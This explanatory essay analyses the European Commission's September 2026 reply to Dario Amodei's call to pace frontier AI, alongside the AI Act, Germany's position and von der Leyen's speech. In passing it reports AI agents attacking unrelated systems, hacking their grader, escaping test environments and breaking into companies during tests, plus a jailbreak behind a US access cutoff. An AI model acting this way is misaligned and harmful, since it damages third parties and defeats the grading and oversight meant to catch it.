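# The European Commission's reply to Anthropic's call to slow AI, September 2026: companies must show that their services are safe

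## Background: the call to slow AI and the European rules already in force

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. In Brussels on Monday 14 September, Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, replied that the European Union favours innovation in AI, but that companies have to prove their services are safe for citizens if they want to operate in the bloc, according to *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

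The reply rests on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Some of its duties had applied to companies like Amodei's for more than a year when he published his call. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observed that much of what Amodei proposed was already binding in the EU and that his post did not mention Europe. How good Regnier's answer was therefore depends largely on what the Act requires companies to show and who checks it.

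### The Commission and its spokespeople

The European Commission is the executive of the European Union, a bloc of 27 countries. It proposes EU laws, which the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the national governments) then amend and adopt. The Commission also monitors how governments apply these laws. In a few fields, including competition and general-purpose AI, it enforces the rules directly against companies. Its commissioners, one from each country, make decisions together under a president, Ursula von der Leyen.

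The Commission's spokespeople present its positions to the press at a briefing in Brussels every working day, where journalists may ask about anything in the news. Regnier answered questions about slowing AI development for the sake of safety at one of these briefings, according to *AB'den yapay zeka şirketlerine güvenlik yükümlülüğü hatırlatması* (Odoğlu, 2026), a Turkish report for the Anadolu news agency. The "reply" to Anthropic was therefore a set of remarks to reporters, not a formal response to the company or a published legal opinion.

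Regnier's statement told the public the Commission's position and carried political weight, but it could not add or waive any legal duty. EU institutions bind companies through regulations and through formal decisions addressed to them. The Parliament and the Council must vote to change the AI Act, except for some technical details that the Commission may update itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the Act.

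The Commission could also change its position later, and a company would struggle to hold it to his words. EU courts protect a company's expectations only where an authority has given it precise and unconditional assurances, and a general comment to journalists does not meet that test.

Regnier's remarks are still decent evidence of how the Commission wants companies to understand their obligations, because he speaks for the institution that enforces the rules in question. But the text of the AI Act takes precedence wherever it differs from his short formula.

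### Anthropic and the call of 12 September

Anthropic develops Claude, a family of AI models that people use through a chatbot and businesses build into their own products. It is one of a handful of "frontier" companies, which build the most capable models of the day. It is also a public benefit corporation, an American form of company that commits to a public purpose alongside profit. Amodei, one of its founders, recalled that he started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 (Amodei, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he wrote this, is a November sequel to the September post.

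On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He used "pacing" to mean slowing capability gains enough for companies to make their models safe and for outsiders to confirm it. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He also committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside testers that work inside an AI company, have nearly the same access as its own risk staff, and may publish their findings.

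Others in the AI industry also wanted a slower pace. Constantin noted that more than a thousand people at AI laboratories had asked for a pacing mechanism in July, and Odoğlu reported that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, backed Amodei on social media.

### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without needing a national law. It also covers companies based outside the EU that offer AI there, so an American firm such as Anthropic must comply for what it sells in the EU.

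Most of the Act sets duties according to the risk of a particular use. It prohibits a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. High-risk systems, which are those in areas the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or medical devices, must pass checks before sale. Chatbots and image generators are subject to lighter duties, mainly to let people know that they are dealing with a machine or looking at its output. The Act imposes almost no duties on spam filters or video games.

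This grading works well enough for products with a known purpose, but badly for the models behind Claude or ChatGPT, because the same model may draft a letter or search software for security holes, and its developer cannot foresee every use. The legislators therefore wrote separate rules for general-purpose AI models. These rules apply to the model itself, however customers use it.

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it and have a policy for respecting copyright, though some of these requirements are looser for open-source releases. Companies whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, test and secure the model, and report serious incidents.

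Supervision is divided in the same way. National authorities oversee most high-risk systems, and the AI Office oversees general-purpose models. The AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency, so when Regnier said what AI companies must prove, he was speaking for the institution that would examine the proof.

### The terms that decide who must do what

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The Act distinguishes the model, which is trained to turn inputs into outputs, from the AI system, which is the product built around it. The system adds features such as a chat window, filters, a memory of earlier conversations and connections to other software. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT models inside it are general-purpose models. The Act sets different duties for models and systems, but Regnier spoke of "services",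 which could cover either.

The provider is the company that develops a model or system and places it on the EU market under its own name. If a software firm in Lyon builds Anthropic's model Claude into a program for sorting job applications and sells the program under its own brand, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, while Anthropic remains the provider of the model. The two companies then have to demonstrate different things.

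"Placing on the market" means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even if it is free, as a chatbot might be. Many duties begin then, so the release date can matter more in law than the date the company finished training the model.

Systemic risk has a narrower meaning in the AI Act than in ordinary speech or banking. It means the risk of large-scale harm in the EU from the most capable general-purpose models. It does not cover smaller harms, such as a chatbot giving one customer bad tax advice. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) lists the Commission's examples, which include cyberattacks, models that escape human control, incidents involving nuclear, radioactive, biological or chemical material, the manipulation of people in harmful ways, and damage to their fundamental rights.

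The legislators chose a rough measure of which models belong in the group, one that officials can apply before anyone has observed damage. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. This threshold is a proxy for capability and does not measure danger. A provider may argue that its model does not belong in the group despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may add a model that does not exceed it.

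The code of practice is a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they meet the duties for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the AI Office. A provider that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must show by other means that it meets them.

### Chronology

The Act's duties apply in stages, and press accounts of when it "came into force" differ as a result. McNeil gave the date as Sunday 2 August 2026. The Act had in fact entered into force two years earlier, on 1 August 2024, and what began on that Sunday was a new stage of application and enforcement. These are the dates that matter for the exchange between Anthropic and the Commission:

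- 2 August 2025: The duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply, including those on systemic risk. Providers of models already on the market before that day have until August 2027 to comply.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties. It can now demand information, fine a provider or shut a model out of the EU market.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes his call to slow the pace of capability gains.
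- 14 September 2026: Regnier replies for the Commission. On the same day a spokesperson for Germany's digital ministry says that a halt in development is not a viable solution for Europe, as Reuters and the Danish agency Ritzau reported in B.T.'s *Tyskland tror ikke på begrænsning af kunstig intelligens* (2026).
- 16 September 2026: Von der Leyen gives her yearly State of the Union speech to the European Parliament and takes up the subject of pacing.

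Providers therefore had duties for a full year before the Commission could punish a breach. The Commission had held its enforcement powers for six weeks when Regnier told reporters that companies must prove their services safe, and it had already begun to use those powers. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission first used them to demand information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

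The powers also arrived at a tense moment. McNeil reported that in the last days of July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and Anthropic said that its own models had broken into three other organisations during testing. Amodei's post, the questions in the Brussels press room and the German ministry's statement all followed within seven weeks.

### Three answers to the same question

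By mid-September, politicians and company leaders were offering three responses to fast-improving AI. Amodei proposed slowing development. Von der Leyen moved partly towards his position on 16 September, when she announced a plan to gather the main frontier laboratories and discuss how Europe could support the industry's efforts to pace development, according to the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026). Like a spokesperson's remark, her speech made no law, but an announcement by the president commits the Commission politically far more.

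Others opposed a slowdown. US officials and some technology executives argued that it could give China an advantage (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*). The German ministry argued on grounds of sovereignty that Europe needs more AI development if it is to depend less on others.

Regnier answered that companies can operate in Europe if they show that their services are safe. This condition does not limit how fast a company improves its models, but the company must show that whatever it brings to the European market meets the rules.

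## What the Commission said on 14 September 2026, and the case for it

RTP's *Comissão Europeia assegura que UE está "na linha da frente"* (2026), a dispatch from the Portuguese news agency Lusa, has the longest quotations from Regnier's remarks at the midday press briefing. A reporter asked whether Anthropic had contacted the Commission as part of this debate, and Regnier said he was not aware of any contact. As far as he knew, then, he was responding to a public essay rather than a proposal made to the Commission.

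Lusa quoted him in Portuguese as saying that the EU was definitely playing a role in this area and could claim with a fair amount of confidence to be "na linha da frente" (at the forefront). He added that the EU had obviously taken all the measures needed to guarantee safeguards for its citizens as AI is developed and deployed. He also reminded reporters that the AI Act was fully in force and that the European authorities were applying it. Regnier may well have spoken in another language, so the exact wording should not carry much weight.

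The central part of the reply, that companies must prove their services safe, comes from one sentence in the Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post carried. Reuters paraphrased Regnier, so even "prove" may be the agency's word. One of the newspaper's headlines read "EU demands AI companies prove safety compliance", and another read "Prove safety before deployment". Both are more specific than the Reuters sentence, and they describe different demands. A company can comply with every rule and still sell something dangerous, and a test before deployment is stricter than a duty to have evidence ready while the product is on sale.

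In the remarks that Lusa and Reuters reported, Regnier neither supported nor rejected a slowdown. He announced no new measure and accused no company of breaking the rules. He had a good reason to avoid taking a position on a slowdown, because von der Leyen was due to address the European Parliament two days later and a spokesperson does not normally announce policy before the president does.

### What the claims assert and leave open

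The claim to be at the forefront is well supported if Regnier meant legislation, but the words Lusa quoted do not include a basis for comparison. Lusa described the AI Act as the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI, and the European Commission describes it on its *AI Act* page as the "first-ever legal framework on AI".

Protection is harder to establish. In July the Commission presented an action plan on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced AI. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the plan consisted mostly of recommendations and that Brussels was relying on negotiated access to American models such as Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability had worried European officials. Three days before Regnier spoke, *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (BDM, 2026) reported that ENISA,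 the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Getting access to Mythos had taken five months of talks with Anthropic.

The United States was arguably ahead on one kind of protection, official testing before release. According to the Axios article *EU tech chief*, the Trump administration had a voluntary framework that could give officials access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and Sam Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, security and democracy, told Axios in early September that the EU was still working on a framework for testing models before deployment.

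Her remark also weakens Regnier's broadest claim, that the EU had taken all the necessary measures. If the Commission was still designing a way to test models before deployment, it evidently thought something useful was missing. He could more cautiously have said that the EU had passed the laws it considered necessary and was still building the means to apply them.

His description of the AI Act as fully in force is accurate in that the whole regulation is law, but some of its duties do not apply yet. The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* noted that Brussels agreed in May to delay the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027. The delay does not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to Anthropic.

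Regnier also said, in Reuters' paraphrase, that the EU favours innovation in AI. This was a general welcome for advanced models. It did not commit the Commission to accept any particular model, or indicate what officials would do about a very useful one whose developer had little evidence that it was safe.

Regnier's condition, that companies must show their services are safe, is the vaguest part of the reply. No company could meet it if it were taken literally, because no test can show that a model able to answer almost any request will never help someone do harm. Regnier must have meant a lower standard, presumably the AI Act's. A listener who did not know the Act could easily have thought he meant something closer to a safety certificate.

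### Which lines were new

Most of this was familiar by September. Regnier had made the main point in April, when reporters asked about Anthropic's cybersecurity models, which were not yet available in the EU. Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026) quoted him as saying that Anthropic had committed to the code of practice and was therefore obliged to assess and mitigate risks, even from a service it might not offer in Europe.

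When Regnier used the word "welcome" in May, he was praising a company for opening its model to officials, not advanced AI in general. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding software vulnerabilities, and he said "We welcome OpenAI's transparency" (Sharecast News, 2026). The talks with Anthropic about Mythos were at an earlier stage after four or five meetings, and his tone towards that company was cooler. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a report by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, quotes him as saying that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos.

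In June the Commission had the opposite worry, that Europe might lose access to American models. On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models, including for European users, after an order from the US Department of Commerce on national security grounds. Regnier responded that the new models "offer significant benefits, including for cyber-defence" but also raise serious cybersecurity concerns (Euronews, 2026), and added that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission held that existing EU laws on cybersecurity and AI could help the bloc manage the risks on its own terms. A day later Virkkunen called powerful AI models "a shared global challenge" and said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026).

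In September, as in June, the Commission's position was that the models are useful and risky, and that European law can deal with the risk. In June it had objected to a restriction on American models, so it would have been awkward to sound three months later as though it wanted fewer of them. This may help explain why Regnier was careful to say that the EU favours innovation.

Virkkunen was more conciliatory on 4 September, ten days before Regnier's briefing. She was in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, for a G20 meeting on innovation, where the American hosts were urging other governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. She told Axios that the two sides often address very similar concerns and that the contrast between them was not "black and white". She also wanted the EU to simplify its rules and become "easier, simpler, faster" for businesses. Regnier did not mention simplification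 in his reported remarks.

Teresa Ribera, a Commission vice-president, was blunter. She said on the same Monday that the EU must keep its rules for large technology companies and AI even if they cause conflicts with other countries, according to RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026). Virkkunen and Ribera can both be right, because a legislator can simplify procedures without lowering protection. But a company that heard both messages might reasonably wonder which requirements were negotiable.

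The main change by September was in the Commission's legal position. In May Regnier could only say what would happen once the Commission had its enforcement powers. By 14 September it had them, and he could tell reporters that the authorities were applying the Act. The Next Web reported that the Commission had sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI providers on 1 September. Regnier was also now using his familiar lines to answer the head of a leading AI company who wanted the whole industry to slow down, a harder question than the ones he had faced in the spring.

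### The case for the Commission's answer

The Commission can start from Constantin's point that Europe already has a binding law, the AI Act. To stay in the market lawfully, companies must follow it even when a competitor catches up, which is when they might abandon a voluntary promise. The Commission can also act without a new treaty or vote. But the AI Act does not contain the antitrust waiver that Amodei also wanted, which would exempt rival companies from competition law so that they could coordinate on safety. Companies would still have to make sure that EU antitrust rules allowed them to agree on a common pace.

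There is also a good case for placing the burden of proof on the companies. A developer knows how it trained a model, what its internal tests found and which safeguards failed. Officials and users mostly learn these things only if the company tells them. If the authorities had to prove danger before they could act, they would depend for evidence on the company they suspected, and the model would stay on sale in the meantime. It is also fair for the developer to pay for the testing, since it earns the revenue. European law already places the burden of proof on drug companies, and few people think that patients should have to prove a new drug harmful. The AI Act is less strict, though, because it does not require official approval before a general-purpose AI model is sold, as the law on medicines does for drugs.

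Virkkunen put the same idea more simply when she said that Europe has "regulation in advance", while in the United States protections often come through court cases. The Next Web tested her claim against an August settlement in which Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, agreed with 51 attorneys general to block teenagers from the two apps overnight, limit them to two hours a day and pay $12.19 billion over ten years. The Next Web argued that European law already expects platforms to work towards such defaults. The example supports the Commission's approach in that lawsuits usually come after people believe they have been harmed. But it also supports the American approach, because the attorneys general obtained specific changes to two products, while the Commission had so far sent the AI companies questions. The settlement also concerns social media, where the harms are more familiar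 than those of advanced AI.

A common rule also has an advantage over voluntary restraint. A company that chooses to spend three extra months on testing gives its rivals time to win its customers, but if every company that sells in Europe has to do the testing, none gains an advantage there by skipping it. Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for internal affairs and migration, told a conference in San Francisco in April that Europe has one AI Act for 450 million people, while the United States has different state rules and no federal regulation for 340 million, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook*. He argued that rules also give businesses some security, and denied that regulation is the enemy of innovation. He conceded that Europe can be slow and inflexible and has to learn from the United States about flexibility and innovation.

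At the G20 meeting, Elon Musk made the usual objection that new things in the EU are "generally default illegal" and that this slows down new technology. This is wrong as a description of the AI Act, which bans only a few practices. The complaint is also odd given Musk's support, less than two weeks later, for Amodei's call to slow down. The two positions are compatible if Musk objects to broad regulation but accepts restraint on the most powerful models. But someone who wants the most advanced AI to develop more slowly has little reason to hold delays from safety testing against the European rules.

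The Commission's last advantage is the size of the European market. Most large AI companies will want to sell to its 450 million people, and they have to accept European conditions to do so. Amodei can ask his competitors to be careful, but unlike the Commission, he cannot shut them out of a market if they refuse.

This power works only on companies that want to sell in Europe, and it is weaker if a developer is in no hurry to do so. A threat to exclude a model also means less if European hospitals and banks need it to find the holes in their own software, because exclusion would then hurt Europe too. In April, Anthropic's cybersecurity models were unavailable in the EU, and European officials were asking for access. In June, an American government order cut off European users' access to two models without any decision in Brussels.

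The market condition had also not ended the Commission's worries by the autumn. On 14 October, Agence France-Presse's *L’UE s’inquiète d’une course à l’IA au détriment de la sécurité* (2026) reported the EU's concern that global competition was so fierce that companies did not seem to spend enough time and resources on testing their models. The Commission had held its enforcement powers for only ten weeks by then, too short a time to call the rules a failure. But the complaint is close to Amodei's. Heine (2026), in *L'Europe entre dans le débat sur la sécurité de l'IA*, had summarised his September message as, in part, calling for more time for testing and oversight.

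## The other answers: Anthropic, Germany and von der Leyen

Regnier's condition concerns what companies sell in Europe. Amodei was writing about an earlier stage, and argued that the speed at which companies build their models had become dangerous. The German government and von der Leyen each responded to that argument within four days, in quite different ways.

### The danger Amodei describes

Amodei is not hostile to AI, which he expects to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He recalled that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He also thinks pausing AI made little sense in 2023, when others first proposed it. The models of that time could not act as coherent agents or deceive people to any serious degree, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He compared studying those models to learning about human psychology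 from experiments on bacteria.

Two developments in 2026 changed Amodei's mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that models had needed only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company, also covered the subject in an essay that *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discussed in June. The institute described a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and stressed that nobody had built one yet. By September, Amodei was writing that a partial form of the process was starting across the industry, including at Anthropic.

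If each generation of models helps to build the next, the time between generations shrinks. Safety researchers then have less time to study each model and design its safeguards, and may not finish before its successor arrives. AI can speed up their work too, and Amodei said in November that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against dangerous AI. His argument therefore depends on AI speeding up capabilities work more than safety work. That is plausible, since developers can measure a model's coding ability far more easily than its honesty, but it is not certain.

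The second development was an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The swarm also tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored its performance.

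Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worried about the same conduct combined with greater ability. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller, which the computers' owners cannot easily get rid of. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected the figure to rise if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

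The estimate is more a warning than a forecast, since Amodei called it his worry and gave it no probability. It assumes that capabilities keep rising at their recent pace and that developers do not correct the agents' behaviour. The window he gave runs from March to September 2027, so the estimate was still untested in December 2026. "Hundreds of billions" is a rough figure, but even if the true one is ten times smaller, there is good reason to fix the problem before such a swarm exists.

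He is more convincing when he says that the problem is not confined to OpenAI. Anthropic had disclosed less severe incidents, and six days after his post Google said that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test. This looks more like a misunderstanding than the OpenAI swarm's behaviour does. But three of the leading developers broke into other people's systems by accident, so it is hard to blame one careless laboratory.

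### What Anthropic proposes

Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Current models are worth studying in a way that 2023 models were not, because they can already cheat, manipulate and attack. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

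The first step is for every frontier company to host embedded evaluators from outside organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Constantin said that in practice this means desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others.

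Anthropic already publishes long reports on its models, but the company decides what goes in them. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The same problem affects any system in which companies have to prove their own safety, including the Commission's. A tester working inside the company can see failed experiments that were left out of the reports.

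Amodei pointed to banking, where public supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison shows that the arrangement is workable, but his voluntary version lacks the legal authority that banking supervisors have. Unless a government makes the arrangement compulsory, evaluators invited by Anthropic have only the access that Anthropic grants.

The second step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Agreements among rivals to hold back their products are generally suspect under competition law, whatever their motives, and Felstead had warned in June that American antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei therefore wanted help from Washington. According to Constantin, he was asking the government either to mediate the companies' conversations about safety or to give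 narrow permission for them.

In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei shares much of the fear that a slowdown would help China. He argued that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing, and his November sequel combined talks with China on safety with continued American export controls. This limits how much slowing he can support. If Chinese companies drew close while the Americans waited, he would face a difficult choice between keeping the lead and taking the extra time.

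*Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) credited Amodei with coining the phrase "pace the frontier", but AI laboratory staff had made the same basic request in a letter in July, two months earlier. Their letter is some evidence that the concern is more than one chief executive's tactic. Many AI staff own shares in their employers, so they are hardly neutral, but they would also bear some of the cost of slower growth.

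Amodei's September post does not mention Europe, as Constantin observed, possibly because the leading companies are American and only Washington can grant relief from American antitrust law. But the omission weakens the proposal, since European law already imposed, in part, the safety measures he was asking governments to require.

### Doubts about Anthropic's motives

Critics pointed out that Anthropic might profit from a slower race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive companies into a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, and was talking about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern was genuine but objected to letting the industry police itself.

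Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, went further and called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable because an agreement to slow down could work like a cartel and protect the companies already ahead. The public would struggle to tell a delay for safety from one that keeps prices up or newcomers out.

The danger could still be real even if these objections are right, because a company can profit from a true warning, as a maker of smoke alarms profits from telling people about fires. But the objections are good reasons for a government to set the terms of any agreement and for people outside the companies to check it. Amodei already proposes part of this in his plan, where he asks for outside evaluators and government permission.

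In November he went further. Amodei outlined five principles for legislation:

- Companies must assess the risks of their models.
- They must submit to testing and auditing.
- They must host embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
- Companies and governments pace the frontier more generally.

He also reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and was taking first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily. This answers Karpf better than the September post did, because a law would take the final decision away from the companies.

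Amodei still expects voluntary action to influence competitors. He wrote that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in it. This is plausible, but the evidence for how strong the effect is comes from his own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

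The industry was divided. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined Altman and Musk in backing the idea, according to Soares. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed on 15 September, arguing that competition already gives laboratories an incentive to build safely, as Stanciuc reported. He has a point about harms that customers notice, because a business will stop paying for a model that deletes its files. His argument is much weaker for the danger Amodei described. Most victims of a botnet would not be customers of the company whose agents built it, so they could not punish the company by switching to a competitor.

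### Germany: Europe needs more development

On 14 September, the spokesperson for Germany's digital ministry rejected a halt, saying that strengthening Europe's digital sovereignty requires development, according to remarks B.T. published in Danish. "Digital sovereignty" here means being able to rely on technology that a foreign government or company cannot withdraw.

Europe had experienced such a withdrawal three months earlier, when the American order of 12 June led Anthropic to shut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had just released. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 was reserved for organisations that Anthropic had vetted. Masnick reported on the American technology blog Techdirt three days later that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted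 the government.

Access returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). The interruption had lasted less than three weeks, but in June a German manufacturer that had built its software around Fable 5 could not have known it would be so short, and no European court could have reversed the order.

The spokesperson did not mention the June episode in the remarks that B.T. carried, but it is the clearest recent illustration of the ministry's argument. If Europe depends on a few American companies for its most capable models, Washington controls part of Europe's economy and cyber-defence. European companies can reduce that dependence only by building their own models, chips and data centres. Seen from Berlin, a halt would favour the Americans because it would keep European companies behind them.

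European models would have protected users in June only if they were good enough to replace the ones that disappeared. Their developers would also need chips and cloud services, many of which come from the United States. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Soares and Jahangir that the EU had not effectively reduced its dependencies, although it had begun to take digital sovereignty more seriously. The ministry's solution therefore requires more development, which is slow.

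#### Does a refusal to halt answer a call to slow down?

Amodei and the German government agree on the narrow question of a halt to AI development. He had not asked for one, and in November he called stopping or pausing development both infeasible and undesirable, which is close to the ministry's own position.

The confusion may come partly from how the story was reported. B.T. writes in its headline and opening sentence that Germany rejects a *begrænsning*, a limit on development, but the spokesperson it quotes rejects a *standsning*, a halt. Only rejecting a limit would contradict Amodei. Other reports also blurred this distinction, and Soares wrote that Amodei's essay argued for a "pause".

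A more generous reading is that the ministry meant Europe should not accept even a partial brake on its own development. Whether that conflicts with Amodei's plan depends on who would have to slow down. Limits on only the most capable models would mostly bind American companies and could give European ones time to catch up, so Germany would have a reason to support pacing. Limits on every developer in the democratic world might preserve the American companies' lead, and Germany's objection would then be serious.

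The ministry could also have objected to the role Amodei wanted for Washington, which was to permit the companies to coordinate and to lead the talks with other governments. A European government that had seen an American order remove two models in June might well hesitate to let Washington help set the speed of the whole industry. This seems a better reason for German caution than opposition to a halt, which Amodei had not proposed. But it does not answer his main claim, because even a fully sovereign Europe with excellent models of its own would suffer if a swarm of somebody else's agents took over the internet.

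### Von der Leyen supports pacing

Von der Leyen gave her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026) in Strasbourg two days after these replies. Much of it was about independence. She told the Parliament that "the fate of Europe must remain in the hands of Europeans", a view the German ministry would share. On AI, however, she sided with those who wanted to slow down.

Von der Leyen warned that advanced models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible". She also spoke of agents that had escaped their test environments and inserted malicious code, and of growing dangers from models that improve themselves. *EU Chief Warns of AI-Powered Hacking, Moves to Rein In Social Media* (Townsend, 2026), a report in the security press, led with the hacking warning. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Soares and Jahangir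 that she had been unusually direct.

She said the heads of the most advanced companies were telling Europe that it was time to slow down on "self-recursive models", by which she evidently meant models that help to build their successors. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." This is a rather thin argument for slowing down. Developers know their models better than anyone, so their call for restraint is notable, but they also have commercial interests, they did not all agree, and a public authority should want its own assessment. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute was unhappy to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale".

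Von der Leyen's support was narrower than Amodei's proposal. Her sentence about slowing down covered only self-improving models, whereas Amodei wanted to pace capability gains in general. She proposed no speed limit and no deadline. The European Commission's summary of the speech lists two AI initiatives besides the planned meeting with the frontier laboratories. The Commission will continue to work with like-minded partners on evaluating and verifying models and on early warning. In November it will present initiatives for industrial AI in health, transport, agriculture and food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space.

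She gave no date for the meeting and named no companies, as Stanciuc noted. Her offer to support "ongoing industry efforts", quoted in The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026), also leaves the initiative with the companies. The like-minded partners included Canada and the United Kingdom, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Canada's prime minister was in the chamber.

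The Commission said the measures due in November were meant to get more AI into European industry. They are easy to mistake for part of the slowdown; B.T.'s *EU vil sætte tempoet ned og skabe sikker og mere klimavenlig AI* (2026) put slowing the pace and creating safer, greener AI in a single headline. Von der Leyen saw no contradiction between slowing AI development and spreading its use. "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology", she said, to get the most value from it. Europe could want the few companies building the most powerful models to slow down while its hospitals and factories adopted existing models faster.

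Von der Leyen and the German ministry both want sovereignty, but the ministry stressed developing the technology, while she stressed using it. Soares and Jahangir called her position a major shift from 2025, when she described European AI as essential to the continent's future independence. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, gave the best reason to doubt that Europe can leave frontier AI development entirely to others. She argued that expertise accumulates at the frontier and includes the ability to evaluate AI systems. If Europe only uses advanced models, it may be unable to judge them.

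### Did she change the Commission's line?

Von der Leyen added to the Commission's earlier reply. Regnier had neither endorsed nor rejected a slowdown on 14 September, so she had no position on pacing to reverse. She also kept his main point by calling the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place". On 21 September, five days after the speech, Soares reported that the EU considered its rules sufficient to deal with increasingly capable models.

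Von der Leyen's speech applied a version of Regnier's formula to social media. She announced a law that would reverse the burden of proof, so that platforms "will have to prove that they are safe for children", in the European Commission's summary. Asking companies for proof remained her preferred way of regulating digital products, but for AI she added a second idea.

That second idea changes the emphasis, however. A listener could have concluded from Regnier's remarks that a company that could show its services were safe had nothing more to discuss with Brussels. After the speech, the same company could expect an invitation to discuss how fast it was developing AI. The phrase "a crucial piece" also suggests that the AI Act needs other measures alongside it. Uuk named several that he thought were still missing, including clear red lines and a credible plan for a system that nobody can show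 to be under meaningful human control.

An invitation is much weaker than a legal duty, and the day after the speech Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) questioned whether Europe could slow AI at all. But the Commission enforces EU competition law, so at such a meeting it could tell companies which forms of cooperation on safety it would accept. Amodei had asked only Washington for that clarity, but he would need it from Brussels too.

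### What had followed by December

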